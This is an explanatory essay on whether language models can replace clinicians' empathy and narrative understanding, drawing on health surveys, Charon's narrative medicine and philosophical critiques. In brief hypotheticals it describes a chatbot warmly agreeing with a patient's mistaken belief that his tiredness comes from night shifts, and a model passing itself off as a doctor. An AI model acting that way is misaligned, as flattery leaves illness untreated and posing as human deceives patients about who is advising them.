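# Whether Language Models Can Substitute for Human Empathy and Narrative Understanding in Clinical Care

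## What clinicians do by listening and talking, and what language models now do

A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces written or spoken replies, and a chatbot is a product that lets people converse with one. Patients ask chatbots health questions, and doctors and nurses use language models to search the medical literature, write up visits and draft messages. In experiments, readers have often rated language models' replies as more empathic than doctors' replies. Doctors and philosophers disagree about what follows from this. Some expect language models to become substitutes that do the clinician's part without a clinician, while others think they can only be supplements that assist a clinician who remains in charge.

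Suppose a delivery driver in his fifties, who has been tired all the time, goes to his family doctor for the result of a blood test. It shows diabetes. Before explaining the result, the doctor asks how he has been and lets him talk. He mentions thirst and broken nights. She asks about his eyesight, his feet and his family, and he says in passing that his father lost a leg. The doctor stops there, because she now knows that "diabetes" will mean amputation and the end of his job to him. She explains what the test measures, tells him that early treatment makes an outcome like his father's much less likely, and waits while he takes it in. They settle on tablets and on meals he can eat in his van. She signs the prescription, books another test in three months and tells him to ring if the tablets upset his stomach. If the treatment turns out to be a mistake, he knows whose decision it was and can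 ask her to account for it.

In those fifteen minutes the doctor has drawn out a history, grasped what the illness means to the patient, explained, comforted, advised and taken responsibility. The physician Rita Charon calls the skill behind much of this "narrative competence", the ability to take in, interpret and act on other people's stories. The tasks overlap. The doctor's remark about early treatment is both an explanation and a comfort, and she could not have made it without hearing about the father. A system might therefore do each task well by itself and still miss the connections between them.

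### Who uses language models, and for what

By late 2026, a patient like the driver may well have shown his result to a chatbot before the appointment, and some doctors now ask about this. In Healthtech Analytics' *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?*, the Pennsylvania family doctor Douglas Spotts says he starts by asking patients what they want to discuss, then asks what they have looked up online and what they have heard from AI.

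About a quarter to a third of American adults use AI for health, depending on how pollsters word the question. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 adults in June for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) and found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. In the same month, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% use AI for health at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier.

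People use chatbots for much of what doctors do by talking with patients. In the Pew Research Center's breakdown of the June survey, 25% of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. 22% use them to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results, and 22% to look for information about treatments. 18% raise matters they are uncomfortable talking about, some of which they may never tell a clinician. Fewer people use them for comfort. In a poll that KFF (2026) ran in February and March, 16% of adults had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, and 9% had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 39% of the public think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think the opposite.

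Many of these people also see a clinician. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that more than half of the respondents in a West Health-Gallup survey used AI before or after seeing a doctor. But only 58% of those who had used AI for physical health told KFF that they followed up with a doctor or other provider, and only 42% of those who had used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason for using AI was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. For some of them, the alternative to a chatbot is probably no conversation at all, and a chatbot can improve on that much more easily than on a good doctor.

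Clinicians mostly use AI tools for reading and writing. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%; 28% used AI to document visits or billing, and 19% to draft replies to patients' messages, up from 9%. The survey ended in early February. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily, though Doximity, the company behind that survey, sells AI tools to doctors.

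Usage logs are firmer evidence of how doctors use AI than their answers to surveys. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Of the queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mainly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, said researchers still know little about how this use affects patients.

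Responsibility is different. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. The company says the product supports professional care and does not replace it, and encourages users to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. Users who have no provider get the same advice. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about any use of AI in their care.

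### What empathy means

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three components, described in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels. Emotional empathy is feeling something in response while still knowing whose feeling it is. Motivational empathy is concern for the other person's welfare and a readiness to act on it. The driver's doctor shows cognitive empathy when she realises that he is frightened, emotional empathy if his fear moves her, and motivational empathy if she wants to help. According to the article, AI can be expected to do well at recognising emotional states, but present systems lack the other two components. *Tool or Companion?* reports that theorists still disagree about how to interpret simulated empathy.

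Researchers disagree about whether clinical empathy requires the clinician to feel anything. *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, a study of a questionnaire for medical students, uses the psychologist Mohammadreza Hojat's definition, which treats empathy in patient care as mainly cognitive. It consists of understanding the patient's suffering, being able to communicate that understanding, and intending to help. *Empathy in patient care* favours a broader account, in which the clinician observes the patient's emotions, feels them and responds to them. Whether a language model can be empathic depends partly on which definition is used. Under Hojat's, a model that reads patients well has most of what clinical empathy requires and lacks, at most, the intention to help, while under the broader account it also lacks the feeling.

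The patients and practitioners in *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy* wanted empathy to include both understanding and feeling. They thought no one can fully understand another person, so a practitioner shows understanding by offering an interpretation ("it sounds like you feel anxious") that the patient can confirm or correct. They also assumed the practitioner would feel something, though not the same thing as the patient.

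These accounts have enough in common to support a working definition of clinical empathy as a clinician's effort to grasp what an illness feels like and means to a particular patient, and to act on that understanding. *Digital clinical empathy in a live chat* treats it as a skill people can learn, not a personality trait.

Expressed empathy is narrower and consists of words or behaviour that convey understanding and concern, whatever lies behind them. Researchers can score it from text alone. *Incorporating Multimodal Directional Interpersonal Synchrony into Empathetic Response Generation* describes a scheme based on emotional reactions (warmth or concern), interpretations (a statement of what the other person seems to feel) and explorations (questions about what they have not yet said). A reply to the driver could score on all three by calling the news frightening, connecting it with his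 father and asking what happened to him. The scorer does not need to know who or what wrote the reply. *Waiting for a digital therapist* cites critics who object that equating empathy with empathic behaviour defines it too narrowly. The article adds that designers who attend only to behaviour may just be producing better mimicry.

Perceived empathy is how empathic a patient or other rater judges a reply or a clinician to be. Some writers define empathy solely as this perception. For example, one definition in *Empathy training for service employees* equates empathy in medicine with the patient's feeling that the physician understands and accepts them.

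The three do not always occur together, even in a single case. For example, the driver's doctor might be running late. She hears the remark about his father, says nothing and keeps typing, and after he leaves she phones a colleague to have his feet examined that week. Her clinical empathy is real, but she has expressed almost none, and he goes home thinking that she did not listen. That evening the practice's software sends him a standard message about how hard a new diagnosis can be. Nobody has tried to understand him in particular, but the message expresses empathy, and he may well feel better understood after reading it than he did in the surgery.

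### Four things that "substitute" can mean

Someone who claims that a language model can substitute for a clinician may be claiming any of the following:

- The words are as good. A reader who compares the two replies finds the model's as clear, accurate and kind as the clinician's.
- The patient feels as well understood.
- Health and decisions turn out as well. The patient's blood sugar falls as far, or the patient makes as sound a choice about surgery.
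- The patient has someone who recognises them and answers for the advice. Recognition here is the mutual acknowledgement of two people as persons whose claims on each other count.

None of these guarantees the next. A reply judged to be well written may leave the patient feeling no better understood, because the person judging it is often not the patient. A stranger may admire a paragraph about coping with diabetes that means nothing to a man who is thinking about his father's leg. He may also react differently to the same sentence once he learns that software wrote it.

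Feeling understood does not by itself make anyone healthier. Suppose a driver with undiagnosed diabetes believes that his tiredness comes from night shifts, and a chatbot warmly agrees. He will be pleased with the conversation, but his diabetes will go untreated. Feeling understood could help, for instance if it leads a patient to mention a symptom or keep taking tablets, but researchers have to show that by measuring health.

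Equal health outcomes do not settle the question of responsibility. A program might adjust the driver's dose for years as well as his doctor would, and then make a harmful error. He may be able to sue a company, but he cannot go back to a person who knew him, made the decision and owes him an explanation. People who agree on all the medical results can still disagree about how much that loss matters, because it is a moral question. Responsibility does not guarantee good care either, since a doctor who takes full responsibility for her patients can still write badly, seem cold and give poor advice.

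### What different studies can show

Evidence on the wording of replies comes mainly from rating experiments. Researchers collect replies to the same patient messages from clinicians and language models, conceal who wrote each one, and ask people to score them. Using the same messages means that differences in the scores reflect the replies and not the patients. The scorers are often proxy raters, people other than the patient who wrote the message. Their scores measure which replies these raters preferred, not how the patient would have felt or what would have happened to the patient's health.

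In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to groups, so half might talk to a chatbot and half to a nurse. With enough patients, the two groups will be alike on average in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the assignment. This makes a trial the best way to find out whether a system changes patients' feelings or their health. The result applies only to the comparison the researchers chose, so evidence that a chatbot does better than a waiting list is not evidence that it is as good as a nurse. Patients also usually know which group they are in, which can affect their answers to a questionnaire more easily than the results of a blood test. If the patients with the chatbot do better, the cause might be its empathy, the information it gives or its availability at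 night.

A cohort study follows people whose care already differs. Researchers might ask patients to rate their doctors' empathy and then count heart attacks over ten years. They can observe many people over long periods and study things no one could assign at random, such as having had a kind doctor for a decade. But the groups may differ in other ways. Kind doctors may also be thorough, and patients who are doing well may rate their doctors higher. Researchers can adjust statistically only for the differences they measured.

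Researchers can measure whether patients believe someone is answerable for the advice, but none of these designs can establish whether anyone is. That depends on law, professional rules, and what it takes to hold someone to account.

Studies of empathy use many different scales, so researchers often convert their results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference, or d. It is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

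d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If one set of replies averages 7 out of 10 for empathy and another set averages 6, with a standard deviation of 2, then d = 0.5.

A more intuitive figure is the chance that a random member of group A scores above a random member of group B. Assume that the scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same standard deviation, s. The gap between two scores drawn at random, one from each group, then has an average of d × s. Its standard deviation is √2 × s, because the variances of independent scores add. The chance that the gap is above zero is therefore

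Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. For d = 0.5 this is Φ(0.354), or about 64%. With no difference between the groups it is 50%; a d of 0.2 gives 56% and a d of 1 gives 76%. So even a d of 0.5, which researchers by convention call a medium effect, leaves the lower-scoring group ahead in more than a third of random pairings.

The 64% comes from comparing different people's ratings, not one person's ratings of both A and B, so it is not the share of patients who would prefer A to B. It is also only approximate when many patients give the top mark, because the scores then bunch at one end of the scale. The value of d depends on the standard deviation as much as on the difference between the averages. The same one-point difference gives a d of 1 if the standard deviation is 1, so raters who mostly agree with each other can produce a large d from a difference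 that a more varied group of patients would hardly notice.

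## The argument that medicine depends on narrative

Charon argued in *Narrative Medicine* (2001) that doctors need skill with stories as well as scientific skill. Her example is a patient she calls Ms Lambert, a 33-year-old woman with Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease, an inherited nerve disorder that weakens the limbs. Ms Lambert uses a wheelchair and is losing the use of her arms and hands. Her grandmother, her mother, two aunts and three of her four siblings have the disease, and two nieces showed signs of it by age two. Her seven-year-old son, Phillip, had seemed to escape it.

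At a routine visit, Charon, the doctor, asks how Phillip is. Ms Lambert says that his feet and legs have become weak and his feet flop when he runs. She knows what this means before any test confirms it. "It's harder having been healthy for 7 years," she says, and she wonders how he will take it. Charon, who had also let herself hope that Phillip would stay healthy, grieves with her.

Charon wrote this scene down and showed it to Ms Lambert at the next visit. As she read, Ms Lambert saw more clearly how much anguish she had been in, and she felt relieved that her doctor seemed to understand it. She then told Charon for the first time that her sisters had dismissed her worries about Phillip as imaginary. She asked if she could show them the page so that they might help her.

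Charon uses the case to distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Logico-scientific knowledge is general and does not depend on who acquires it. A neurologist who tests Phillip's nerves should get the same readings as a colleague in another hospital. Narrative knowledge is an understanding of one person's situation as it unfolds over time, and people reach it through feeling as well as reasoning. A doctor needs logico-scientific knowledge to recognise that a boy with weak feet and this family history probably has the disease, and narrative knowledge to see that seven healthy years have made the news harder to bear. In an interview with Peede (2018), published as *Doctor of Narrative Medicine*, Charon put the contrast in terms of sample size, saying that her science teaches her about "the N of 10,000" and the humanities about "the N of one".

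This distinction matters for substitution because Charon describes the scientific observer as "replaceable". If part of what a doctor knows about a patient comes from her own engagement with that patient, neither a colleague nor a machine can simply take over from her.

According to Charon, patients want a doctor to help them understand what is wrong, why it happened to them, and what their future holds. A doctor can use a blood test to diagnose a delivery driver's diabetes, but the result won't explain why he has it and his brother doesn't, and average survival figures won't show whether he can keep his job. Charon thinks such questions often have no clear answer, but that the doctor must still face them with the patient.

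Charon also claims that doctors who cannot take in a story give worse care. The patient might leave out part of the story, hold back the most frightening question or feel unheard. The doctor might then order unfocused, needlessly expensive tests and miss the diagnosis. The patient might not follow the treatment, or might seek another opinion. Charon writes "might" throughout, and she presents the idea that narratively skilled doctors treat patients more effectively as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

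Ms Lambert's case supports only a little of this. She felt relief and disclosed something important, but hers is a single case, told by the doctor whose method it illustrates, and nothing in it changed the course of Phillip's illness. The case is also hard to use against language models, because a page of prose helped her, and a model with good notes of the visit could write one. Her relief, though, came from believing that her physician understood her, and she might have felt differently about the same page if software had written it.

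### The argument in four premises

Charon was writing two decades before the public had chatbots, and she did not compare doctors with machines. Her case bears on language models only with a further premise, which comes last here:

1. Good care depends on what patients tell.
2. Patients tell it selectively, and part of its meaning lies in the order, the omissions and the tone.
3. Grasping that meaning takes a listener who interprets the story and is moved by it.
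4. Only a human listener can do this.

If all four are true, good care depends on a human listener.

There is good evidence that care depends on what patients say. *The Roots and Ramifications of Narrative in Modern Medicine* (2016), a history of the idea, cites studies in which careful attention to the patient's history was enough to diagnose three-quarters of people referred to hospital outpatient clinics. This premise also holds for chatbots, which depend on what patients say even more than doctors do because they cannot press on an abdomen or notice a limp. But the studies do not show that doctors need to attend to how patients tell their histories, since a history can lead to a diagnosis just by containing the right facts.

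Charon's way of listening illustrates the premise about order, omission and tone. She told Peede that she listens for where a story begins, when the tears come and when the tempo shifts. She tries not to sort what patients say into bins such as acid reflux or gallbladder disease while they are still talking. An example from the doctor John Launer, quoted in *The Roots and Ramifications of Narrative in Modern Medicine*, shows what such sorting can miss. A patient asks whether she has a bunion and needs an operation, and sometimes "yes" is a sufficient answer. But she may go on to say that she slept badly because of a job interview, tripped over the bad toe on the way there and made a mess of the interview, and that her husband is furious because they need the money. Her main problem may then be the toe, the anxiety or the debt.

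A model that receives only text can identify the order of this story and some of what is missing from it. It cannot detect tears or pauses, although software that processes speech can detect some of them. A doctor answering a written message also lacks these cues. The premise therefore implies a limit on what a model can extract from a typed complaint, but it gives no reason to think that a machine could never interpret a story.

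The premise that language models most seriously challenge is that understanding a story requires a listener who both interprets it and is moved by it. If a model can work out from a transcript that the driver is thinking about his father's leg, without being moved, then interpretation does not require being moved. Defenders of the premise can answer that feelings help a listener interpret. Charon wants doctors to ask themselves questions such as "Why do I feel irritated or distracted or sad as I listen to her?" A doctor who notices her own sadness has a clue that a transcript may not contain. The psychiatrist and philosopher Jodi Halpern bases a fuller theory of clinical empathy on this kind of emotional attunement.

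This answer is plausible, but it implies that unmoved listeners will miss things that moved listeners catch, which researchers can check when they test how well AI systems take patients' histories. People may also value a doctor's being moved for reasons unrelated to accuracy, for instance because they think a frightened person deserves it. That is a claim about what doctors owe patients, so a model's skill at interpretation would not refute it.

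Charon assumes, without arguing for it, that only a human listener can do these things. She describes medicine as an enterprise "in which one human being extends help to another". Even if she is right, human listeners may not usually do them. She wrote because doctors often fail to recognise what their patients are going through, and she calls narrative medicine an ideal. A model that responds less well than Charon did to Ms Lambert might still do better than a doctor who keeps typing.

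### Which parts of narrative competence text can test

In 2001, Charon defined narrative competence as the ability to acknowledge, absorb, interpret and act on stories, and her later definition added being moved by them. A researcher could test some of these abilities more fully than others using only what a doctor or a model has written.

| Ability | In the driver's consultation | What text alone could show |
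|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | The doctor stops at the remark about his father's leg | Whether a reply takes up a passing remark that researchers have planted in a message |
| Absorb | She connects it with his job and the symptoms he has described | Whether a reply connects details from different parts of a long account |
| Interpret | She realises that "diabetes" means amputation and unemployment to him | Whether a reading matches what the patient says he meant |
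| Be moved | His fear affects her | Only whether the words express concern |
| Act | She prescribes, books another test and answers for the plan | Whether the advice fits the story, but not whether anyone follows it through |

Acknowledging and absorbing are the easiest to test, because the researcher knows what is in the message. Interpreting is harder to test because, according to Charon, a patient's words can have several meanings, some of them contradictory, so there is no single correct interpretation. The patient is the best judge, but he may not know what he meant until someone offers him an interpretation, just as Ms Lambert understood her own anguish better after reading about it. A kind message does not prove that its writer was moved, whether the writer is a doctor or a chatbot.

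Charon told Peede about a young man with digestive trouble who said that his body felt like a metal pipe. She repeated the image to him, and said that such patients reply "That's exactly right!" The skill is in picking that phrase out of everything else the man said, since any chatbot can repeat a phrase. A researcher could test a model for this skill by giving it the whole conversation and seeing which words it returns to.

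Educators have mostly measured narrative competence by asking people about themselves. In *Development and Validation of Narrative Competence Scale for Medical Students*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided it into four dimensions: beliefs about narrative, the construction of a narrative (listening, understanding, thinking and representing), the relationship with the patient, and the use of all this in care. They asked 200 medical students in Taiwan to rate their agreement with statements about each dimension on a six-point scale. The answers were highly consistent. But scores for constructing a narrative and relating to patients correlated at 0.816 (1 is a perfect correlation), so the scale barely separates understanding a story from getting on with the person who tells it. A language model could also fill in the questionnaire, but its answers would not measure how it handles a patient's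 story.

Some scholars doubt that anyone can fully measure narrative competence. *The Roots and Ramifications of Narrative in Modern Medicine* leaves open whether it is a definite set of skills or just as much a philosophy of practice. If it is partly a philosophy, Charon's followers could reasonably deny that a model practises narrative medicine even if it passed every test in the table's last column.

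### Does everyone live life as a story?

Other critics think narrative medicine rests on a mistake about people. In *Against narrativity* (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson attacked two popular ideas: that people naturally experience their lives as stories, and that they need to do so to live well. Ahlzén sets out the dispute in *Narrativity and medicine*, a 2019 critique in the journal *Philosophy, Ethics, and Humanities in Medicine*. Strawson distinguishes people who feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the future ("Diachronics") from people who have no such feeling ("Episodics"). He counts himself among the Episodics. He knows he is the same human being who did certain things decades ago, but does not feel that they happened to the self he is now. He also thinks looking for a coherent story in one's life generally gets in the way of understanding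 it, partly because storytellers tend to revise.

Angela Woods, a medical humanities scholar, applied the objection to illness in a critique of the sociologist Arthur Frank. Frank holds that illness wounds a person's sense of self and that telling a story helps to heal the wound. He prefers the "quest" story, in which the sick person accepts the illness and makes use of it. Woods argues that Frank leaves no room for people who do not experience their lives as stories, or who choose not to narrate them. She also thinks that storytelling can impose order on experiences that have none, and that some people express illness better without words.

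Defenders of narrative have responded with weaker claims. Marya Schechtman, another philosopher, accepts many of Strawson's criticisms. She no longer holds that people must consciously live their lives as a unified story, but she argues that a person needs a mostly implicit sense of how the events of her life are connected, which she can put into words when she has to. Daniel Hutto makes an even weaker claim, that understanding their reasons in narrative form is one important way people understand and shape themselves, without claiming that people are narrative selves.

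Ahlzén largely agrees with the critics about the theory but accepts much of the practice. He agrees with Charon that medicine has paid too little attention to patients' experience, though he notes that practice varies widely and that Swedish patients report high satisfaction in surveys. He thinks the claim that everyone needs a life story is probably false and perhaps dangerous. He also doubts that doctors need the tools of literary theory, since an interest in patients and in good fiction may serve them as well. But he thinks stories matter to some degree to everyone, particularly to people who have fallen ill, and that to say otherwise would be "to deny the obvious".

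The four-premise argument does not depend on the grand claims that Strawson rejects. It requires that patients give accounts that a listener can misunderstand, which Strawson does not dispute. An Episodic with chest pain still has to tell a doctor when the pain started and what he was doing at the time, and he may mention the worst symptom last.

The criticism applies more strongly to confident interpreters. Suppose the driver was never close to his father and is mainly worried about needles. A doctor who has decided that the amputation explains everything will comfort him about the wrong thing. A language model could make the same mistake if it has learned from many other accounts that a parent's illness usually explains a patient's fear. Either could avoid the mistake by offering the interpretation as a guess and letting him correct it. Woods's point about wordless experience is a particular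 problem for text-only models because, unlike a doctor, they cannot see a patient who has stopped talking.

### What studies of training have measured

If narrative competence improves care, teaching it to clinicians should help their patients. Most courses are built around workshops. *Implementation and Evaluation of a Pilot Narrative Medicine Curriculum* describes these as involving close reading of a literary text, discussion, and writing in response to a prompt. Close reading means paying slow attention to how a text is worded and put together. In a randomised trial, *Narrative medicine as a teaching strategy for nursing students*, the students heard a two-hour lecture, read narrative works for 45 minutes and spent another 45 minutes learning how to write their own. They then wrote and shared stories from their clinical practice. The trial measured the students' professionalism, empathy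 and capacity for caring.

Other studies have concentrated on the learners. Daryazadeh, Adibi and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a narrative medicine program on reflective capacity and empathy*, gave 69 medical interns in Iran seven two-hour sessions and compared their reflection and empathy with those of 66 interns who did not attend. Remein, Childs and colleagues (2020), in *Content and outcomes of narrative medicine programmes*, reviewed 55 programmes described up to 2019, of which 41 reported some evaluation. On average, 88.3% of participants agreed that their programme had positive outcomes. The better-described quantitative evaluations found improvements in empathy, relationship-building and clinical skills, among other things, but they used 32 measures, only seven of them validated. Many compared the same people before and after a course, so they could not separate the effect of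 the course from that of whatever else the students learned in the meantime.

Ahlzén sharply criticizes one study, co-written by Charon, of a one-month elective for fourth-year medical students. Only twelve students took part, all by choice, and half had already studied humanities at university. In surveys and focus groups they said their communication had improved, but Ahlzén thinks such a keen group, with six faculty members teaching it, was bound to say so. He adds that a review of experiments on reading found little or no effect on readers' ethical capacities, though these experiments did not examine years of reading or guided group discussion.

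A few studies have used firmer measures, with mixed results. *Reimagining medical education* describes research in which obstetrics residents who learned through narrative cases did better in a structured clinical examination than residents taught conventionally. That is evidence about performance, though in an examination rather than a clinic. In *A narrative medicine intervention in pediatric residents led to sustained improvements*, no quantitative measure of residents' well-being showed a statistically significant change. The improvements in the title come from answers to open-ended questions, in which residents described a sense of community, an outlet for self-expression and personal growth.

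Researchers know much less about what happens once the learners are back at work. Huang, Asdary and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of narrative medicine on medical students' readiness for holistic care*, note that earlier reviews found short-term gains in empathy and communication but could say little about long-term changes in behaviour or clinical practice. Their synthesis of 13 studies with 1,158 participants lists "improved patient care" as an outcome, but they identified it by coding passages in the published studies, not by comparing patients' health. They also found that some students avoided the emotional parts of the work or disengaged from it. *Evaluation of learning outcomes of humanities curricula in medical students*, which examined earlier reviews of humanities teaching more broadly, also found few papers on long-term effects in clinical practice.

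The improvements that Remein and colleagues list do not include better health for patients. Research on training has therefore barely tested Charon's hypothesis that narratively skilled doctors treat patients more effectively, a quarter of a century after she proposed it. Opponents of language models cannot cite this research to show that patients will become sicker if their listener lacks narrative competence, but the lack of evidence does not show that narrative competence makes no difference.

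### Reading AI-written records as anthologies

Language models now write some of the text that doctors read about their patients, and Schwartz and Lanphier (2025), in *The new narrative medicine*, argue that this makes narrative skill more necessary. They propose that clinicians treat a model's output as an anthology. A model that condenses a medical record handles the words of patients, nurses and doctors much as an anthology's editor handles other people's writing, collecting it, putting it in order and introducing its main themes. Clinicians who used to write the record become its editors and readers. Schwartz and Lanphier want them to read it as closely as a student of literature reads a poem, checking its accuracy and logic and also considering who produced it, in what context, and how they themselves respond to it.

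In one hypothetical example, Schwartz and Lanphier consider DAX Copilot, Microsoft software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. A patient says she has not been taking a medicine because she cannot get to the pharmacy. The software might write that she cannot get her prescriptions because of transport problems, or it might write that she is "non-compliant with medication", a phrase it could have picked up from older records. The first note might lead someone to arrange a delivery, while the second might lead the next doctor to think she is careless. Schwartz and Lanphier do not estimate how often this happens.

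Choosing between those two phrases requires interpretation, and the software does this before the doctor reads the draft. The doctor has the final say, but is interpreting an account that the software has already interpreted. Schwartz and Lanphier warn that the draft can look like a neutral account when it actually reflects the records on which the developers trained the model.

Close reading can catch a loaded phrase like "non-compliant", but it is much less useful for catching omissions. Suppose the driver's note says "father: diabetes, leg amputation". This is accurate, but it doesn't record that he brought this up in passing, or that it frightened him. His own doctor may remember, but a colleague who sees him three months later has only the note. Charon teaches readers to ask who is telling a story and why they tell it in this way. Those questions are an odd fit for a machine's summary,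 which may leave out a detail only because such notes usually do, whereas a patient's omission may be a clue to what he fears.

A reader who suspects a gap therefore needs to be able to check the patient's own words, either in a transcript or by asking the patient. Charon learned about the sisters by showing Ms Lambert what she had written. Patients could check AI-written notes in the same way, though a patient who spots a mistake still needs a clinician with time to discuss it.

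The proposal's weak point is the time it takes. Schwartz and Lanphier acknowledge that close reading takes longer than skimming, and that their approach changes clinicians' work without reducing it overall. Microsoft, by contrast, promotes DAX Copilot with the claim that doctors who use it spend 24% less time on notes and see 11.3 more patients a month. If doctors use the saved time to see extra patients, they will have little of it left for close reading. Schwartz and Lanphier think editing could make clinicians either more alert to how records frame a patient or passive, and they call for tests to find out which. A clinician who approves drafts without reading them closely would still sign the record, but the software would have done most of the interpreting.

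## The argument that empathy needs a human being

For much of the twentieth century, doctors tried to keep their feelings out of their work. William Osler, a widely admired physician, told them to seek equanimity, a calm that the sight of suffering could not disturb. By the 1950s and 1960s this had become the ideal of "detached concern", in which a doctor suppresses her own emotions and helps patients out of duty. Doctors thought they needed objectivity for difficult diagnoses and steadiness for painful procedures, and they feared that too much feeling would wear them out. The paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos, in *Empathy in the Age of AI*, thinks medical training still teaches this detachment, while also marking down students who don't sound sympathetic.

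Jodi Halpern argues that doctors who stay detached miss information. On her account, a doctor who sits with an anxious patient begins to feel a little anxious herself. The feeling draws her attention to the patient's worry and helps her imagine how his situation feels to him, so she asks him about it. Halpern calls this "engaged curiosity". A doctor cannot make herself share a patient's feelings, but she often comes to share them when she chooses to pay attention.

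Halpern treated a businessman in his late fifties after a rare nerve disorder suddenly paralysed him from the neck down. She approached him gently and sorrowfully, which made him ashamed, and he lost interest in talking. When she came back, she spoke briskly and asked what he disliked about talking with her. He shouted at her about his useless doctors, she listened calmly, and he began to trust her. She thinks he did so because she kept trying and he could see her following his feelings as they changed. A doctor could have planned the brisk manner in advance, but would have had to respond to the shouting as it happened.

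Resonance can also mislead. Halpern belonged to a team treating a woman in her fifties whose husband left her just after surgeons had amputated her second leg. She refused dialysis, and within a day the whole team shared her view that her future was hopeless. They increased her morphine and she died. Halpern later concluded that they had absorbed the woman's despair without questioning it, although she had recovered from the same despair after losing the first leg. *Doctors have feelings too* (*JAMA*, 1988) had similarly warned that an emotional reaction can be specific to the doctor and lead to the wrong treatment.

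Critics doubt that empathy is a reliable guide. Stefanello (2021), in *Your pain is not mine*, points out that people empathise more readily with those who resemble them, and that doctors and patients often have little in common. She also cites nine experiments in which people predicted a partner's preferences and opinions no more accurately, and perhaps less accurately, when told to take the partner's perspective. This evidence counts against doctors who only imagine what a patient feels. It is less damaging to Halpern's view that doctors should then ask the patient, though a language model can also ask.

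In *Clinical sympathy* (2019), the philosopher Carter Hardy thinks medicine accepted empathy only after redefining it as a mental skill without feeling, so that detached concern continued under the name of empathy. *Between scientific capital and emotional capital*, a 2026 study of Swedish medical education, raises the same concern about courses that emphasise cognitive empathy. A language model that identifies a patient's fear and replies suitably, without feeling anything, is an extreme case of this redefined empathy. If Halpern is right about detached doctors, such a model should have similar failings.

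### Why some philosophers think empathic AI is impossible or unethical

Halpern made that case with two other philosophers. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, accept that AI may eventually simulate many kinds of thought and may become good at cognitive empathy. They deny that better engineering could ever give it clinical empathy. Their argument has four steps:

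1. Clinical empathy is emotion-guided imagining of the patient's experience.
2. It improves care because patients experience it as it happens.
3. AI cannot empathise in this way, because it lacks both the emotional resonance that guides the imagining and the wish to help that directs a clinician's attention.
4. An imitation, which they call "empathy*", either deceives patients or fails to bring the same benefits, and it teaches people to expect less of clinicians.

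Montemayor and colleagues first argue that people empathize by resonating with others and then imagining from there. They use an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein to reject the common view that I see your expression, remember how I felt when I looked like that, and infer that you feel the same. People don't discover that they are sad by noticing that their heads are hanging, so they have no stock of matched expressions and feelings from which to infer what others feel. According to Montemayor and colleagues, AI can only match expressions to feelings.

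They claim three benefits for clinical empathy. Patients disclose more, often after first giving a hint. For example, a patient may say anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back" and wait to see whether the doctor has noticed the anxiety before saying more. Patients also follow treatment more closely when they trust the doctor, and a major predictor of trust is their impression that the doctor is genuinely worried about them. Finally, cancer patients who feel their doctor empathised while giving the diagnosis cope better and seek treatment and support more actively.

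The conclusion that empathic AI is impossible rests on the third step, which is less secure than it looks. Montemayor and colleagues say that the provider of empathy needs attention that follows the other person's shifting emotions and aims at helping. They also say that "the provider of empathy needs no qualitative states", meaning no special felt quality, so the step does not depend on machines lacking consciousness. They say their objection would apply even to a conscious machine that was not organic, because it would still lack the right motivation.

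Montemayor and colleagues conclude that a system without such motives can only accidentally care for anyone. "Accidentally" is too strong, because a smoke alarm has no wish to save lives, yet it does not sound by accident when the kitchen is on fire. A developer could train a model to notice when patients are frightened, and test how often it succeeds. Montemayor and colleagues, who wrote before the release of ChatGPT, also describe AI as applying rules about hypothetical patients to data about a real one. A language model can respond to the driver's remark about his father's leg although nobody has written a rule about fathers. This ability does not give the model a wish to help him, but the lack of such a wish no longer shows, by itself, that the model will miss what matters to him.

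### What evidence about human doctors leaves open

The second step has a different problem. Montemayor and colleagues base the three benefits on research into human clinicians. Suppose patients whose doctors seem worried take more of their tablets than patients whose doctors seem indifferent. The patients may be responding to the doctor's empathy itself, to its outward signs, or to their belief that another person is worried about them. In human doctors these usually occur together, so comparing one doctor with another cannot separate them. (How much clinicians' empathy improves health in the first place is a further question.)

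Language models separate empathy from its signs and from the patient's belief in it. A model that passes for a doctor produces the signs and the belief without the empathy, while one that the patient knows to be a model produces only the signs. Montemayor and colleagues accept that the better outcomes require the patient to feel empathised with. If that feeling is enough, a good imitation might bring the benefits too. They can reply that only a real empathiser will keep producing the feeling over a long illness. Studies of human doctors have not tested this prediction about how patients will react.

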